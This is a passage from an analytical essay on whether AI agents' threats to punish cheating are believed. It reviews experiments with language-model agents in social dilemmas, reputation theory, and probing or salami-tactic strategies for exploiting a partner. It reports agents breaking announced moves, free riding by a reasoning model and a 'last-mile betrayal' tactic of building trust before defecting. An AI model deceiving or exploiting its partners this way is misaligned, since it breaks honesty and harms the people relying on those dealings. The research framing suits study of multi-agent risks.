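Teo's results might be specific to one model family. Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a game with the same payoffs and cost of punishment on twelve downloadable models from several families, reported in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. The option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment, or more than 10 tokens.

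These agents were willing to punish. The median model bought punishment in 97 per cent of its runs, spending about 2.5 points per agent per round. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never bought any, and their contributions did not change. Across the models, contributions fell more where agents spent more on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84). This pattern could arise because badly aimed punishment lowers contributions, or because agents punish more when contributions fall.

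Many of the groups had little need of punishment. Without it, seven of the eleven models with complete results contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. Four finished at 97 per cent of the endowment or higher, so punishment could hardly improve the result but could do harm. The agents may have punished so often simply because the prompt included the option and a request for numbers.

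At least one result points the other way. *Bias Cascade* (2026), a study of social simulations with language models, describes groups in which an initial round of punishment raised contributions, which then stayed higher without further punishment. This would be expected if the latent threat of punishment were working. But the study counted punishment as a success if contributions were simply higher with it than without it, so the effect could be much smaller than in humans.

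Bin Tareaf's other tests suggest why such results may conflict. Listing the two actions of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, with every payoff unchanged, reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. When results are this sensitive to wording, we can infer little about one model and prompt from a finding about another.

### Groups that reward instead

In these experiments, the researchers decided whether punishment would be available, but in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) left that choice to the agents. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents each chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent either gave another agent one token or took away three.

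The tests date from early 2025, and developers have since replaced all the models tested. GPT-4o agents chose the sanctioning group 97.5 per cent of the time and Llama-3.3-70B agents 99.6 per cent, but they almost always gave rewards rather than punishments. GPT-4o's ratio of punishments to rewards rounded to zero, and no model's exceeded 0.88. People in the experiment the researchers based their tests on gave 1.66 punishments for every reward.

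The ratio doesn't show whether the models would have punished a cheat. Neither GPT-4o nor Llama-3.3-70B produced any free riders, which the researchers defined as agents that contributed a quarter of their tokens or less, so the groups that cooperated best gave their members little cause to punish. Rewards also make sense for a group, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four.

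The agents' written reasons suggest that they understood what sanctions are for. One Llama agent wrote that a full contribution might influence how others rewarded or punished it, although agents using the same model hardly ever punished. Another agent used o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Such models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This agent said it contributed nothing because its group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation". Agents using o1-mini joined the sanctioning group only 28 per cent of the time, and 69 per cent of their decisions counted as free riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues took this and similar results as a sign that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating. The evidence is thin for some models, since o1-preview and the strongest setting of o3-mini each had a single run.

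### Penalties that nobody has to impose

An agent can also announce a sanction as a rule. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six agents propose rules for their group and vote on them every ten turns. The agents were built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They did this in a public goods game, a trading market and a small grid world where they gathered resources. In the public goods game, an agent could pay one token to remove three from another player.

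In 30 runs across the three settings, no agent proposed a rule that members should pay to punish offenders. The agents did write penalties into their rules, such as a "5% penalty for contributions below threshold". But these rules don't specify who must impose the penalty or bear its cost, so they announce a punishment without requiring any agent to choose whether to carry it out.

The researchers compared these rules with others that an automated search had found by trial and error. The search produced direct orders, including one to contribute all 10 tokens each round and another to spend a token punishing anyone who did not. In the public goods game, groups under these orders scored 0.472 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules. It is unclear how much of the difference came from punishment, because the order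 to contribute everything could have raised the score on its own.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. They may be right, but the game gave agents another reason not to punish. An overseer removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so a player that spent tokens on punishing others risked being removed.

When the researchers changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, groups under the fixed orders did worst, because the orders still required them to contribute and to punish anyone who refused. A developer can write punishment into an agent's instructions, but the agent may then punish partners who are behaving sensibly.

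### Leading models stop cooperating with defectors

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) comes closest to testing punishment in the leading commercial models of 2026. The study covers 25 models and 38 games. Nine of the more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played against scripted opponents such as tit for tat, grim trigger and one that always defects.

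In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated, but only 4.5 per cent after its opponent defected. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 62.8 and 0.4 per cent. But Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent), so a partner could profit by cheating it.

This is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro retaliate, but it covers only the least demanding kind of retaliation, because an agent that answers a defection with another loses nothing in that round. In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation also hurts members who did nothing wrong.

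Affonso compares the Gemini models to grim trigger, but this claims more than the figures support. The figures depend only on the opponent's previous move, and some opponents defected in every round. Refusing to cooperate with a constant defector is ordinary self-protection, whereas grim trigger would also keep punishing a partner that had returned to cooperating.

The final round is more revealing because the cooperation games had a known length of ten rounds, and no model could retaliate after the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in that round, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time. This suggests that the prospect of retaliation kept Gemini cooperating in earlier rounds, and that Opus cooperated at least partly for some other reason. The exact percentages deserve little weight, since these models played only one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

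One of the 38 games lets an onlooker pay to punish somebody else's unfair behaviour, but for that group of games Affonso measures offers and rejections, not spending on punishment. Newer models have already replaced the ones that Affonso tested, and no published experiment seems to have let the leading models of 2026 pay to punish a single cheat in a group. It is therefore unknown whether larger models would target cheats more accurately than Teo's small ones. The 32-billion-parameter model's better accuracy suggests that they might, but it is one model in an unstable set of results.

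### Does a stated threat predict what a model will do?

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of words and actions in *When Agents Lie*. They placed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in groups of five that played six different games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced its intended move to the group and then chose its actual move. The announcements concerned the agent's own next move, not what it would do if another agent cheated, so they were not threats. Simulated nuclear crises come closer to testing threats themselves.

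How often an agent broke its word depended heavily on the game, so a model's honesty in one game was a poor guide to its honesty in another. When all five agents used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but did so 61.9 per cent of the time in another. The rate ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent for Llama-4-Maverick.

One of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, has five diners who split a bill equally. Each would rather order the expensive meal, but all are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents nearly always broke their word and ordered the expensive meal. Llama agents broke theirs just as often, but by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. An empty threat would also pair a harsh announcement with mild conduct, but these agents attached no condition to what they said.

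The agents' private plans were a better guide to what they would do. In the settings where agents broke their word most often, they had planned more than 90 per cent of the breaches. Some of this consistency comes from the design, since the prompt for the final choice showed the agent its plan again. In one game, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 per cent of its breaches. A partner would also not normally see the plan.

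An outsider also cannot rely on incentives to predict when an agent will break its word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of games played once, reports that nine models sometimes broke promises even when this hurt both themselves and the group. In groups of five, they did this at average rates of 3 to 14 per cent.

Experience made some agents more truthful. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6 per cent in the second and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 improved similarly in the public goods game. But these agents saw after each round whether everyone had done what they announced, whereas agents can't see whether a threat to punish cheating will be carried out until someone cheats.

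In the mixed groups, a single Llama agent didn't consistently punish the agents that cheated it, even though doing so would have raised its own payoff. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Among four Claude agents, Llama earned 0.02 a round on average, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 against their 2.37. Llama could have protected itself and ended the others' gain by ordering the expensive meal too, but the gap lasted for all ten rounds. If the others always ordered the expensive meal, the payoffs imply that Llama still chose the cheap one about half the time among Claude agents and about a third of the time among GPT-5.2 agents, even after seeing them break their word.

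On present evidence, a model's stated threat is a weak guide to its conduct. No study has tested this directly by asking a model what it would do to a cheat, then giving it a real cheat and a sanction that lowers the model's own payoff. In the closest studies, announcements often fail to match actions, groups adopt penalties that nobody has to impose, and small models that do give up some of their payoff to punish often punish the wrong agent. Leading models do seem to reliably stop cooperating with a partner that has just defected. A partner in a two-party deal with one of them therefore has some reason to expect this response, whether or not the model has threatened it.

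## Would a new or hostile partner believe the threat?

A newcomer can't tell from an unbroken record of cooperation how an agent treats partners who cheat. To judge whether it would punish them, the newcomer has to look at the agent's incentives, its conduct towards others, or its internal workings.

### How sure a newcomer has to be

Suppose a newcomer thinks that its partner plays grim trigger with probability q, and otherwise goes on cooperating whatever happens. Let T be the payoff from cheating a cooperator (5 in the prisoner's dilemma used so far), R the payoff when both cooperate (3) and P the payoff when both defect (1). Steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ). A newcomer that cheats gets T in the first round. In every later round it gets P if its partner punishes and T again if not, so its expected payoff is

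T + δ[qP + (1 − q)T]/(1 − δ).

Setting R/(1 − δ) at least equal to this and multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δq(T − P), and hence

q ≥ (T − R)/(δ(T − P)).

With δ = 0.9, the threshold is 2/3.6, or about 0.56. This is the figure that kept the two deluded cooperators of the first section honest. It rises quickly when conditions get worse:

| Situation | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
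|---|---|
| Payoffs 5, 3 and 1, with δ = 0.9 | 0.56 |
| The same, with δ = 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The same, with δ = 0.6 | 0.83 |
| δ = 0.9, but cheating yields 9 instead of 5 | 0.83 |
| δ = 0.9, but the partner punishes for three rounds and then forgives | 0.87 |

The last row needs its own calculation. Against grim trigger, a newcomer that cheats and is punished gets 14 instead of 30, a loss of 16. If the partner forgives after three rounds, the newcomer can return to cooperating and get about 27.1, a loss of only 2.9. Cheating that goes unpunished gains the newcomer 20 in both cases. Forgiveness limits the damage from accidents, but a newcomer must be much surer that a forgiving partner's threat is real before it will decide not to test it.

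The newcomer is tempted to cheat because it suspects that its partner is too kind to punish. Dal Bó and Fréchette's players were instead afraid to cooperate, because they might meet a constant defector. A reputation for generosity reduces that fear but strengthens the newcomer's suspicion.

### How a small doubt can protect a bluffer

The threshold concerns what the partner would do, and a partner that doesn't like punishing may still have a reason to punish. The standard model is Selten's chain-store game of 1978, which extends the story of the incumbent firm and the newcomer. A chain store faces possible rivals one after another, and each sees how the store treated those before it. Common sense suggests that the store should start a price war against the first rival to enter, to frighten off the rest.

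Selten showed that this reasoning fails if everyone knows how many rivals there will be. When the last rival enters, the store has no one left to deter, so it shares the market. The second-last rival can work out that a price war against it would not change what happens next, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, back to the first, so they all enter and the store shares the market every time. Selten found this implausible, which is why economists call it the chain-store paradox.

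Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by making rivals slightly unsure which type of store they face. In their worked example, a rival gains 0.5 by entering if the store shares the market and loses 0.5 if the store fights, so it stays out only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at least one half. An ordinary store loses 1 by fighting and nothing by sharing, but the rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance that this store is of another type, which prefers to fight.

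That 10 per cent is enough to keep out every rival except the last three. If an ordinary store gave way, it would reveal its type and every later rival would enter. While many rivals remain, giving way would cost it far more than one price war, so it would fight as the aggressive type would. The early rivals know this and stay out. The pretence stops being worth its cost only near the end. The third-last rival enters, and an ordinary store then fights with a probability of one third.

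In a series of 100 rivals, 97 stay out without ever having seen a fight. They are right to believe the store would have fought them, so their belief differs from the superstitions described earlier. Milgrom and Roberts published a companion article in the same issue of the journal, with models closer to real institutions.

For AI agents, this means that a newcomer may believe the threat even if it thinks far fewer than 56 per cent of its possible partners are true punishers, as long as the others have a reason to imitate them. But an agent has that reason only if it considers later encounters when it responds to a cheat. A frozen pricing program does not, and a language-model agent that handles each conversation separately has no obvious stake in the next one. Its developer or owner does, and could instruct it to punish for the sake of its other copies. This is an inference from the theory,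 and nobody seems to have tested it.

A hostile partner may have a reputation to protect as well. Kreps and Wilson also modelled a single rival that can enter repeatedly and whose own payoffs are uncertain. Each side then tries to outlast the other, and both may keep fighting even though each will almost certainly lose by it in the short run. A partner that believes a threat may therefore still fight if it wants others to think it is stubborn.

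### Public and private tests

The store's willingness to fight depends on whether later rivals can see what it does. Suppose it earns 2 from each rival that stays out, and a rival enters with ten more to come. If the ten can see what happens, fighting costs the store 1 and keeps the next seven away, for an expected gain of 13, while giving way earns it nothing from then on. If the ten will never hear of the encounter, they will behave the same way whatever the store does, so fighting would only cost it 1 and an ordinary store gives way.

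A partner that tests a threat in private may still provoke a fight. Kreps and Wilson note that their result is unchanged when a single rival has repeated chances to enter, so the store also has a reason to fight a partner that expects to return. Threats are weakest against a partner that tests once, in private, and does not come back.

An adversary that can choose whether to test a threat publicly or privately will therefore do it privately. Many dealings between agents will probably be private anyway, because companies keep the terms of their negotiations confidential. Secrecy also helps the attacker when there are many copies of one agent, because it can use what it learns from one copy against the others while their owners learn nothing.

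Public information can weaken a threat even when nobody tests it. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds news to the chain-store game: in every period, rivals receive a noisy signal of the store's type, regardless of what the store has done. If the store is only pretending to be aggressive, the signals gradually reveal this, so it gains less from defending a reputation that will not last.

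Deterrence can survive this only if fighting costs the store little enough. Dilmé and Kolb prove that above a certain cost, the store can't deter all its early rivals, however long the series. Greater patience does not remove this limit, although a very patient store would gain enormously from permanent deterrence. The outcome is close to Selten's, in which every rival enters, when the news reveals almost everything, and close to that of the 1982 model when the news reveals almost nothing.

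Published evaluations of AI models could plausibly have the same effect as this news. A report that a certain model seldom punishes cheats would weaken the bluff of every agent built on it, and would help any agent that does punish to stand out. The comparison has limits, because the theoretical model assumes that everyone draws correct conclusions from the evidence and acts on them. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a study of reputation penalties for language-model agents in marketplaces, starts from two ways this assumption fails. The platform sees only noisy and biased complaints, not what happened. The seller is a language model that responds to the wording of its prompt, so a penalty that would deter a perfectly rational seller may not deter it.

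### Strangers may not recognise a punishment

A threat can also fail because the two partners have different ideas of what counts as an offence. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning sellers in the pricing game described earlier, at eight cost levels. The pairs averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 on a collusion index like the earlier one, but measured in profits instead of prices. After a forced price cut, the typical pair showed the familiar pattern of punishment and recovery.

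The researchers then froze the programs and paired each with one it had not trained with. When the new partner had trained under identical conditions, apart from the random seed that started its training, profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there however long the frozen programs played. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found a similar collapse, of 80 per cent.

In a second test, the stranger also had different costs from the old partner. The index fell by 72 per cent on average, less than in the first test, but this doesn't mean that 28 per cent of the threat survived. Cooperation broke down most completely when the costs were equal or nearly equal. When the gap was wider, the average was higher mainly because the seller with the lower costs did well.

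Eschenbaum and colleagues traced the breakdown to the lack of matching responses described earlier. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but return to it by quite different paths after the same price cut. One pair returned to it after every disturbance, while another moved permanently to a different price after some of them. When the researchers put one member of each pair together, the new pair could end up at any of several outcomes, none of which was the price both had charged in training.

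Belief in a threat is barely relevant for such programs, because a price cut that worked as a punishment on the old partner may not work on the new one. Renewed learning restored fairly high profits, as in Calvano and colleagues' rematching test, but the researchers judged it too slow for practical use in a market.

High prices did survive in new pairings when each program could see only its own last price and not its rival's. Profits were then almost the same as in training, and at the higher cost levels they were well above the competitive level. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion and warn that companies might reach it by agreeing on how to design their programs.

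However, a program that can't see its rival's price can't punish a price cut, so these programs are more like the agents that never consider cheating than like punishers. Their prices stayed high with strangers because those prices didn't depend on the partner's behavior. For the same reason, a hostile partner should be able to undercut them indefinitely without provoking a response.

### A partner that has studied a copy

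A hostile partner may be able to test the threat before it meets the agent. Anyone can download an openly released model, and many others are available for a fee, so an adversary can rehearse against something close to the agent. It doesn't lose the agent's cooperation by doing this, and the agent never learns of it.

Such a copy can raise an adversary's expected payoff. Without one, an adversary that puts the chance of punishment at 0.6 will cooperate, since that is above the threshold, and earn 30. With a faithful copy, it can find out in advance whether the agent will punish. If the agent will, the adversary cooperates and still earns 30, but if not, it cheats and earns 50. Its expected payoff rises to 38. The whole gain comes at the expense of agents that had no punishment ready and were protected only by the adversary's uncertainty.

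Copies are rarely that accurate. An agent in use has its own instructions, tools and memory, and the experiments with language models described above gave different results when the researchers changed a few words. This uncertainty protects an agent somewhat, but it also makes it hard for the agent to prove that it really would punish cheating. Even if the copy retaliates in every test, some other way of cheating might still work.

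Reading an agent's rules can answer questions that repeated trials can't. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the idea of *program equilibrium* for games in which players submit programs to choose their moves, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines the equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by replacing its own program after seeing the other's.

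The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two players who both submit it get 3 each. A player that submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching, even if they meet only once. Unlike grim trigger, this program deters even a partner that plans to cheat and leave, because it responds in the same round. The players never see the punishment carried out, but they don't have to trust that it would be, because it is written in the code.

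*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that, with commitments of this kind, a single meeting can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself. Without them, supporting that range of outcomes usually requires repeated play. The paper also warns of significant practical hurdles.

The simplest program would treat an otherwise identical partner as an enemy because of an extra space in its code. More flexible programs search for a proof that the other program will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that such reasoning can be made fully rigorous on a small scale. It proves what happens when any two of eight short programs meet, and the Lean proof system checked the proofs. People wrote some of them and an AI agent wrote others.

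A large neural network has no such short text to reason about. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* therefore proposes using language models as approximate interpreters, which judge what a program will do without proving it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* reports that language models can write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. An agent that can recognise a genuine commitment can also look for loopholes in it, so an agent should be confident that its rules are sound before disclosing them.

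Disclosure also works only if the partner knows that the code it has read is the code that will run, and that the owner can't replace it halfway through. Where disclosure is easy and safe, an agent that refuses it gives others some reason to suspect a bluff. Companies currently have many innocent reasons to keep an agent's instructions secret, so refusal is only weak evidence of a bluff.

### What agents can learn about one another today

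*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent account of how agents from different organisations meet. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared it for the Australian government. It describes the situation in mid-2026 based on conversations with selected companies, so it is an informed overview rather than a survey.

Such meetings were still uncommon. Most companies used agents for internal work that people or software could check, or for narrow tasks in dealing with customers. Few had deliberately connected agents to one another. When an agent negotiated with outsiders, the other side was usually human. Walmart, for example, used agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, and freight companies used agents from HappyRobot to agree rates with carriers. But consumers had begun to send their own agents to deal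 with customer service, and pricing programs already responded to one another many times a day in online marketplaces.

The penalties for cheating depend on the setting. If one company runs all the agents, it can shut down or correct any of them. If several companies work under shared rules, they can agree on procedures for disputes and on periods in which either side may cancel a deal. These sanctions fall on the company behind the agent. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent itself. They also stress that an agent may behave in ways its owner neither intended nor knew about, so a company's fear of a lawsuit protects its partners only as far as the company controls its agent.

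Bans from trading are harder to find. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace that automatically suspends agents when their prices move together suspiciously, but it is a hypothetical example of good preparation. On the open internet, where no shared rules apply, there may be nobody to impose a ban.

The main obstacle is that an agent can cheat one partner and approach the next under a new name, and no authority can compel agents to keep a lasting identity. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human owners, roughly 90 each. Payment networks have made more progress on identity. Since January 2026, holders of certain Australian bank cards have been able to let an agent buy things through Mastercard's Agent Pay, and the merchant and both banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. That is useful,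 but it doesn't show how the agent has treated its partners.

Most systems for recording agents' conduct are still only planned. Project NANDA, based at MIT, is building a registry that would list agents together with signals such as accuracy and past incidents. Reid and colleagues set two requirements for a reputation system on the open internet. It must stop agents from registering new identities to escape a bad reputation or create fake endorsements. It must also correct for how language models tend to give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise feedback. As of August 2026, they found no system in use that met either requirement.

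Deterrence depends on the chance that a punishment will actually reach the cheat. Suppose a newcomer is certain that its partner punishes, but sees an even chance that it could keep coming back under new names and be welcomed each time. The effective q is then 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.56, so the newcomer cheats.

A punisher's reputation is also weaker when agents can't identify one another. The chain store's rivals stayed out because they knew they faced the same store as everyone before them. If an agent gives up some of its own payoff to retaliate, but its next partner can't tell that it did, the retaliation doesn't deter that partner.

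Reid and colleagues advise companies that deploy agents on the open internet to assume that any partner may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. One reason is a tactic they call last-mile betrayal, in which an agent uses a good record in many small dealings to build trust, then defects when the stakes are highest. Even a reputation system that met both requirements would not fully solve this, because the agent's record would be accurate until the betrayal.

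## How can small violations wear down a threat without setting it off?

A partner that doubts a threat can test it with an offence too small to be worth punishing. A *probe* is a violation that an agent commits partly to learn whether punishment will follow. If none does, the agent can go a little further next time. An agent uses *salami tactics* when it advances through a series of violations that are each too small to be worth punishing but may together amount to a grave one.

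In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of a child whose parent has forbidden it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and the parent never sees a moment that clearly calls for action. Threats between states have the same weakness, because nobody can define every offence in advance. No government would start a war over a few drunken soldiers who wandered across its border. Violations below some level don't trigger the threat, and usually nobody knows exactly where that level is.

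A careful prober also keeps an excuse ready. A state might fly a plane over a border, for example, and blame a navigation error if anyone objects, so it can withdraw without seeming to back down. If nobody objects, it flies again, and the earlier flights become a precedent. The flights then extend what the other side tolerates as well as testing it.

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) treats each slice, or small violation, as a *fait accompli*, a change that one side makes without asking and the other must then accept or try to reverse. A state that threatened war to prevent the change now has to start the war itself to undo it. Maass cites research by Dan Altman which found that since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by *fait accompli* than by coercive threats. But small seizures frequently lead to armed conflict, according to US Army War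 College Press' *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*.

### Small steps towards a hidden threshold

Suppose a victim will punish once its total losses pass a threshold. The prober doesn't know the threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. If the prober takes 50 at once, it has a 1 in 2 chance of crossing the threshold. If it takes 50 in steps of 1, the first step carries a risk of only 1 in 100, and the fiftieth a risk of only 1 in 51 if no punishment has come by then. But the overall chance of crossing the threshold is still 1 in 2.

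Small steps do have other advantages. A single leap that crosses the threshold overshoots it by 25 on average, while steps of 1 never overshoot by more than 1. The prober can also stop as soon as the victim reacts. Both advantages matter if the punishment grows with the excess. They don't help against a victim that responds to any crossing with the same ruinous penalty and takes back all the prober's gains. *Threatening thresholds?*, a study of shared natural resources, similarly finds that users may experiment gradually when the damage depends on how far they exceed a threshold.

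All this assumes that the victim adds up its losses. If the victim looks only at the size of the latest step, a prober that takes small steps avoids punishment almost entirely. The table shows the chance that a prober that takes 50 in total will be punished.

| How the victim decides | One step of 50 | Fifty steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compares its total loss with a fixed threshold | 50% | 50% |
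| Compares the latest step with a fixed threshold | 50% | 1% |
| Compares the latest step with a threshold it draws afresh each time | 50% | 39% |
| Compares its total loss with a threshold it draws afresh each time | 50% | Almost 100% |

The last two rows describe victims whose tolerance varies unpredictably. Each step gives such a victim another chance to react, so a prober can't assume that a violation it got away with before is still safe. Schelling gave similar advice to states that can't define their commitments exactly, arguing that a reputation for occasionally overreacting may make loopholes less inviting.

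Many victims probably fall somewhere between adding up every loss and noticing only the latest one, because old grievances fade. *Threshold-Safe Shock Absorption in a Compartmental Voter-Flow Model* (2026) works out the mathematics for a different subject. If a burden decays at a constant rate ρ, the most that someone can add over a time T without crossing a threshold D is just under D(1 + ρT). For example, if a victim punishes once its outstanding grievance reaches 10, and the grievance fades at 10 per cent a period, a patient prober could take almost 60 over fifty periods without being punished, whereas a victim that forgot nothing would punish once its losses reached 10.

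Few experiments bear on which rule language-model agents follow. In a demonstration in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), researchers made an agent's opponent take too much in one round. The agent retaliated, then cooperated again after the opponent made a generous move in the next round. It responded to the latest move each time, but the test used one large violation, so it doesn't show how the agent would respond to many small ones.

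In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that defected at random, at rates the researchers set. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 remained forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. With the payoffs used earlier, a partner that defects in a quarter of rounds against a steady cooperator earns an average of 3.5 a round instead of 3, and its victim earns 2.25. These models are long out of date and their opponents were not trying to exploit them, but the experiment shows that tolerance can differ sharply between models given the same game and instructions.

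Fontana and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the prompt listed. This matters here because an agent that relies on its prompt can't add up losses that the prompt leaves out.

### When is a slice worth punishing?

The thresholds so far were arbitrary, but Maass's model derives one from the victim's interests. Let r be the cost of retaliating, v the chance that retaliation reverses the loss, i the size of the slice and x the further losses the victim expects if it gives way. The victim does better to accept the loss when

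r > v(i + x).

Suppose the victim loses 10 points whenever it punishes, punishment always works, and the prober wants to take 30 slices, each worth 1 point to the victim. A victim that weighs each slice by itself compares 10 with 1, never punishes, and eventually loses all 30.

A victim that treats each slice as a precedent for the rest compares everything it still stands to lose with the 10 it would lose by punishing. It still stands to lose 30 at the first slice and 11 at the twentieth, so it would punish at any of the first twenty. At the twenty-first only 10 remain, so from then on it has no reason to punish, and the last ten slices are unprotected even though the victim looks ahead.

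If such a victim knew the prober's plans, it should punish the first slice, and the prober would never reach the last ten. But the victim can't see those plans, so it can't tell whether a slice is the first of thirty or an isolated lapse. If it punishes only when its expected losses exceed 10, then at the first slice it must believe there is more than a 31 per cent chance that the prober will take the rest. That threshold rises to 45 per cent at the tenth slice, 60 per cent at the fifteenth and 90 per cent at the twentieth. Each slice adds evidence of a pattern but leaves less to save. If the victim's suspicion grows too slowly, punishing never seems worthwhile.

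The prober therefore gains by making each slice look like the final one. Maass cites Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, when Vladimir Putin first described the soldiers there as local self-defence groups and only later admitted that Russian servicemen had backed them. Maass adds that a state reveals its ambitions if it takes slices too often or too openly.

The example makes two assumptions that favor the victim. The first is that retaliation always works. If it works only half the time, the victim stops punishing when 20 slices remain instead of 10. The second is that one punishment ends the violations. A prober that resumes after each punishment can make the victim lose 10 repeatedly, and a victim that expects to punish twice needs more than 20 slices at stake to justify it.

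A victim gains more from reducing its own losses when it punishes than from making the punishment harsher, because those losses determine how much harm from violations it will tolerate. If the victim lost 3 by punishing, only the last three slices would be unprotected. Maass therefore advises governments to prepare responses short of war, and to rely on deterrence by denial where they can. He links the problem to the stability–instability paradox, the claim that a strong deterrent against serious violations makes minor ones safer to commit.

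An agent that tolerates small violations protects cooperation when partners make mistakes, but it can also gain a reputation for patience that makes it a safer target. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Some of GPT-5.2's opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond aggressively.

### Taking one victim at a time

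A prober can take its gains from several victims instead of one. Each victim then suffers a single loss, and the others have to decide whether that loss concerns them. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models this decision with one attacker and two possible victims. If both victims fight, each does better than by surrendering, but a victim that fights alone does worse. All three know which victim the attacker wants more, and the attacker approaches that one first. The second victim would join the fight if it knew it was next, so it stays out only when the attacker might have a reason that applies only to the first.

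The bystander therefore weighs the chance that it is next, given that the attacker found the first victim worth attacking, against the loss it would expect from joining the fight, as a share of what it would lose if conquered. In one worked example, the attacker wins a joint fight 20 per cent of the time, and fighting does each victim 40 per cent as much harm as being conquered would. The bystander then joins only if it puts its chance of being next above 60 per cent.

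How likely it is to be next depends on the cost of attacking, c. In the example, the attacker's possible gains from the two victims are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that the second victim is worth attacking, given that the first one was, is

(1 − c)/(1 + c).

If an attacker loses nothing by attacking, this probability is 1, so the bystander knows it will be next. At c = 0.25 it is 0.6, exactly the bystander's threshold. When c is higher, an attack looks more like the result of a special grievance, because an attacker would not accept such a loss without a strong reason, and the bystander may reasonably stay out.

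Surprisingly, a small increase in the cost of attacking can make both victims less safe. When the cost is between 0.2 and 0.25, the prospect of joint resistance deters every attack. Just above 0.25, if the bystander stays out, the probability of an attack on the first victim jumps from zero to about 94 per cent, and the second victim's risk rises from zero to about 56 per cent.

Above 0.25, joint resistance is still an equilibrium, so victims that expect to resist together can still deter everyone. The jump occurs when their expectations change. The result therefore doesn't imply that victims should make attacks easier. Che and colleagues support the model with historical illustrations such as the Munich Agreement of 1938, but they have not tested it in an experiment.

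A promise of mutual defence can remove the bystander's temptation to wait if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. At c = 0.5, the bystander's chance of being next is only one third, but a penalty of just over 27 per cent of the loss from conquest would make it join the defence. A non-aggression pact between the attacker and the bystander has the opposite effect, since it reassures the bystander and leaves the first victim without help. Che and colleagues show that a potential victim that expects a third party to help it later also has less reason to defend the first victim now.

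Victims that want to act together also need a rule for deciding when someone has broken the terms. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies this choice for coalitions of four and finds a trade-off between credible deterrence and the risk of escalation. Suppose each of four members independently recognises a real violation 60 per cent of the time and mistakes an innocent act for one 10 per cent of the time. If any one member can trigger retaliation, the group punishes 97 per cent of violations but also 34 per cent of innocent acts. If all four must agree, it punishes almost no innocent acts but only 13 per cent of violations. Small violations are the hardest to tell from accidents, so they are the most likely to go unpunished by a cautious group.

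### Exact thresholds or vague ones?

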